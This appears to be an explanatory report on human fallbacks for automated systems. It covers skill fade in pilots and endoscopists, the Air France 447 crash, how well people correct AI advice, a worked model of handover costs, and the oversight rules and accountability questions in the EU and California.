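A fast response can also be a poor one. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Measuring only the time until a driver touches a control would make these drivers look like the better fallback.

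The hazards in such experiments are usually familiar, such as a stopped car or a blocked lane. The results therefore show how quickly people return to ordinary driving, but provide little evidence about how they handle novel conditions. A driver who looks up to find police cars holding back all the traffic would have to work out what was happening as well as resume steering, and would presumably need longer.

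### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues also tested how well pilots fly when the automation is off. Their 16 pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

| Task in the simulator | Result |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during the arrival | 1 significant error in 48 attempts |
| Navigating the whole procedure without the flight computer | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
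| Flying with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height |
| Flying with every airspeed reading wrong | 15 of 16 set off the stall warning |

The pilots could still steer the aircraft well, but had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what was wrong. Nearly all said aloud that there was a problem with the instruments. But when one altimeter was faulty, five of the 16 never checked the others, which were working, and all five strayed from their altitude.

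When every airspeed reading was wrong, half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to have more warnings. This suggests that following the flight closely maintains the relevant skills, but the study can't establish this because nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation. The researchers had also switched off the system that normally reports instrument failures and told the co-pilot not to help.

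In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of 19 experienced doctors before and after four Polish centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the following three months, when the software was used for only some examinations, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

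Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been busier. The rate at which they found advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for cancer, did not change.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before they had the AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. The trial didn't count smaller growths, so it could have missed a loss of skill at finding those.

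Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss is temporary. The doctors in their study had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. The Polish doctors were closer to the position of a human fallback, who normally has the machine's help and suddenly has to manage without it.

AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with the software did better in their later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews such studies and concludes that nobody yet knows how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. The Polish and Norwegian studies both cover doctors who had learned to find growths by eye, so they cannot answer Bainbridge's question about people who never did the work unaided.

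### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, one of the displayed speeds fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. His colleague saw that they had lost the speed readings, and soon told him several times to descend. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. By then the aircraft had climbed and lost speed, and it soon stalled.

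A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped because the aircraft was flying so slowly and at such a steep angle that the computers rejected the speed readings. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The recordings end less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

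The crew were vigilant enough to notice at once that something was wrong, but they failed to work out what was happening. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the French investigators' description of a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to shock when the autopilot disconnected, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling that high-altitude flight requires.

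The co-pilot at the controls had practised for false airspeed readings in a simulator four months earlier. Like the pilots in the surprise experiments, he had trouble when a problem he had practised came without warning. He also had little recent practice flying by hand on real flights. In the previous 30 days, he had been on duty for 61 flying hours but had made only two take-offs and one landing.

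The pilot needed only to follow a simple standard drill, which is to hold a known pitch angle and engine power until the readings can be trusted again. A computer could do this too. The difficult part is recognising that the speed reading is wrong and the aircraft is flying normally.

Like other famous accidents, this one is poor evidence of how often people fail. The investigators examined 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings at cruising height, and the crews kept control in all of them. The crash was exceptional, but it shows how badly a takeover can go even with qualified people and a fault that lasts under a minute.

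### Do people correct machines where machines are weak?

A person who can't take over in time might still help by checking a machine's advice. This would be most useful if people accepted the machine's answers in familiar cases and rejected its mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people can serve as a fallback when an AI system faces unfamiliar cases. Participants saw the system's prediction and then made their own. They predicted whether a defendant would break the law again or identified a person's profession from a short biography. Some cases resembled the system's training data and others did not. For example, the researchers could train a system on older defendants and test it on younger ones.

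In familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to do worse than the AI alone, because they overruled it when it was right. The gap was smaller in unfamiliar cases, and in the tests about defendants, people with advice sometimes did slightly better than the AI. In those tests, people were also less likely to accept a wrong prediction when the case was unfamiliar. This is some evidence that people add more where the AI is weak.

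But the benefit was small, and the gap could narrow just because the AI did worse. In the biography task, people were more likely to disagree with the AI in familiar cases, whereas a good fallback would disagree more in unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. This made the AI seem more useful but didn't improve their decisions, and those participants were more likely to focus on a defendant's age and race. The participants weren't judges or other specialists, who might know better when to disagree.

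In an experiment with more than 225 radiologists, an AI system trained on about 250,000 X-rays was more accurate by itself than three-quarters of them, yet giving them its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, said in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that the AI's advice helped radiologists when it was confident, but when it was uncertain they would have done better without it.

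One reason is that the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Another is that they counted the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The chance of disease is then 4 in 13, or 31%. If the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and the radiologist multiplies by four again for the same shadow, the odds become 16 to 9 and the chance appears to be 64%.

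This is a problem for fallback arrangements, because machines usually hand people the cases they are uncertain about. A hospital might do better to give those X-rays to a radiologist without the AI's estimate. However, uncertain cases aren't necessarily unfamiliar ones, and a machine can be confident but wrong about a condition that is new to it. In a related experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure. In cases where the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone.

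### When handing over does more harm than good

Handing over to a person too often can make a system less safe, even if the person copes better than the machine with novel conditions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 episodes of driving or flying, 10 might be novel.

The machine fails in 30% of novel episodes and a standby person in 20%. Out of ten novel episodes, the machine recognises five and hands them over. On average, it would have failed in 1.5 of those five and the person fails in 1, so handing over prevents 0.5 failures. The machine handles the other five itself.

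The machine also hands over some of the 9,990 routine episodes by mistake. A person who has to take over suddenly fails in 0.2% of these, compared with 0.02% for the machine. The net benefit is

failures prevented = F · (mₙ − hₙ) − R · q · (hᵣ − mᵣ)

Here F is the number of novel episodes handed over, R is the number of routine episodes, and q is the share of routine episodes handed over by mistake. The machine's failure rates are mₙ in novel episodes and mᵣ in routine ones, and the person's are hₙ and hᵣ.

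| Routine episodes handed over | Failures prevented in novel episodes | Failures added in routine ones | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 fewer |
| 2.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 more |

At 1%, the person gets about 20 unnecessary takeover requests for every necessary one, and at 5% about 100. People may respond more slowly after that many false alarms, which the example doesn't account for.

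The result also changes as machines improve. If a better model also failed in 20% of novel episodes, handing over to the person would prevent no failures there, and every mistaken handover would do harm with no benefit to offset it. The person's 20% has to be the failure rate for someone on standby. If a designer measured 10% with drivers already in control and assumed that standby drivers would do as well, the designer would expect twice the real benefit.

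Finally, the example treats all failures as equally serious. If novel episodes caused far worse accidents than routine ones, handing over could still be worthwhile at 5%.

### Other fallbacks

Bainbridge recommends choosing a fallback according to how quickly the system can go wrong. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual response may be good enough. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response can't be made reliable and a failure would be intolerable, Bainbridge says the system should not be built.

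Where stopping is cheap and simple, Bainbridge would have the machine shut itself down. Suppose that in the example above an automatic stop failed in 10% of novel episodes and 0.05% of routine ones. Even if it stopped 5% of routine episodes by mistake, it would prevent 1 failure and add only 0.15.

Stopping when automation fails is safe only in the right place, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Stopped robotaxis reportedly blocked some emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but the software didn't recognise that someone was under the car.

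**Remote assistance.** One remote assistant can help many vehicles, but has seen nothing of the journey before a request arrives and depends on cameras and a working connection. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut Waymo's cars off from their assistants, although the company later blamed a backlog of requests. Remote assistance works much better for a car stopped at a confusing junction than for one about to drive into a closed lane.

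A second machine on standby doesn't get bored or forget its skills, but it helps only if it fails in different conditions from the first. The Air France jet had three airspeed probes, and ice affected them all. A useful second machine might estimate airspeed another way, for instance from satellite positions and the wind.

The machine can also be the fallback for the person, as Fitts recommended. F-16 fighters have software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a trainee pilot who had passed out in a turn. The software does only this, though, and couldn't take over the rest of the mission.

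Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using simulators where that is too risky. In the example above, having people handle an extra 1% of routine episodes would add about 0.18 failures. If this practice cut their failure rate in novel episodes from 20% to 10%, it would prevent 0.5 failures, more than it added.

The pilots in Casner's study needed practice at navigating and diagnosing faults more than at steering. Those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge suggests teaching general strategies for diagnosing faults that nobody can simulate.

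### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it automatically, overrule it and stop it. The Act covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, but leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

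The article specifies what an overseer must be able to do but sets no minimum success rate. A company could provide a stop button and good instructions without testing how often people press the button in time. Such a test would have to include rare failures after long periods of normal operation, when people are likely to do worst.

An international regulation requires cars that drive themselves on motorways to normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover, before they begin to stop by themselves as a second fallback. That is longer than most drivers in Zhang's studies needed to respond, but much less than Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily.

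California's rules focus on people outside the car. In April, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced standards for the licences, permits and training of remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also answer calls from police and other emergency workers within 30 seconds. The announcement mentions no limit on how many cars one assistant may handle, although the blackout showed that too many simultaneous requests can be the problem.

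Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using automation to let airlines fly with fewer pilots, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, that no colleague would be there to catch mistakes, and that the resting pilot would be groggy just after waking. A second pilot doesn't guarantee safety. Air France 447 crashed with two pilots at the controls and a third who came back too late to help, although a lone pilot would have had no colleague to point out that the speed readings were wrong.

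### Authority and accountability

There are reasons to keep a person in charge even if a machine copes better. Some emergency decisions are about who should bear a loss, such as whether to ruin an expensive plant to reduce a small risk to its neighbours. A machine may predict the consequences more accurately, but that doesn't give it the right to choose between them. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

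People with authority over an automated system can step in without the skills of a standby driver. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can order robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must direct any cars already inside to leave within two minutes. This lets a fire chief act on information the cars don't have.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep people as the fallback. Sánchez points out that when a doctor decides unaided, an identifiable, licensed person is responsible, while responsibility for an AI system's decision is spread among its developers, the organisation that installed it and its users. The doctor can explain the decision and can lose their licence for making it carelessly, which gives them a reason to object when something looks wrong.

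A company can also use a person on standby to absorb the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the rest. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver had clearly neglected the job, but people are known to do this kind of job badly.

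In May 2026, a French court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", citing inadequate training and the known risk of icing. A lower court had cleared them in 2023 because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) said the new ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and announced an appeal.

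Holding someone accountable is fair only if that person had the information, time and power to act differently. A standby driver with a few seconds' warning often has none of these. The managers who decide where a fleet may drive and when its cars should hand control to the driver have weeks to decide and can see all the test results. California's new rules place some of the responsibility on the manufacturer by letting police issue it a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.
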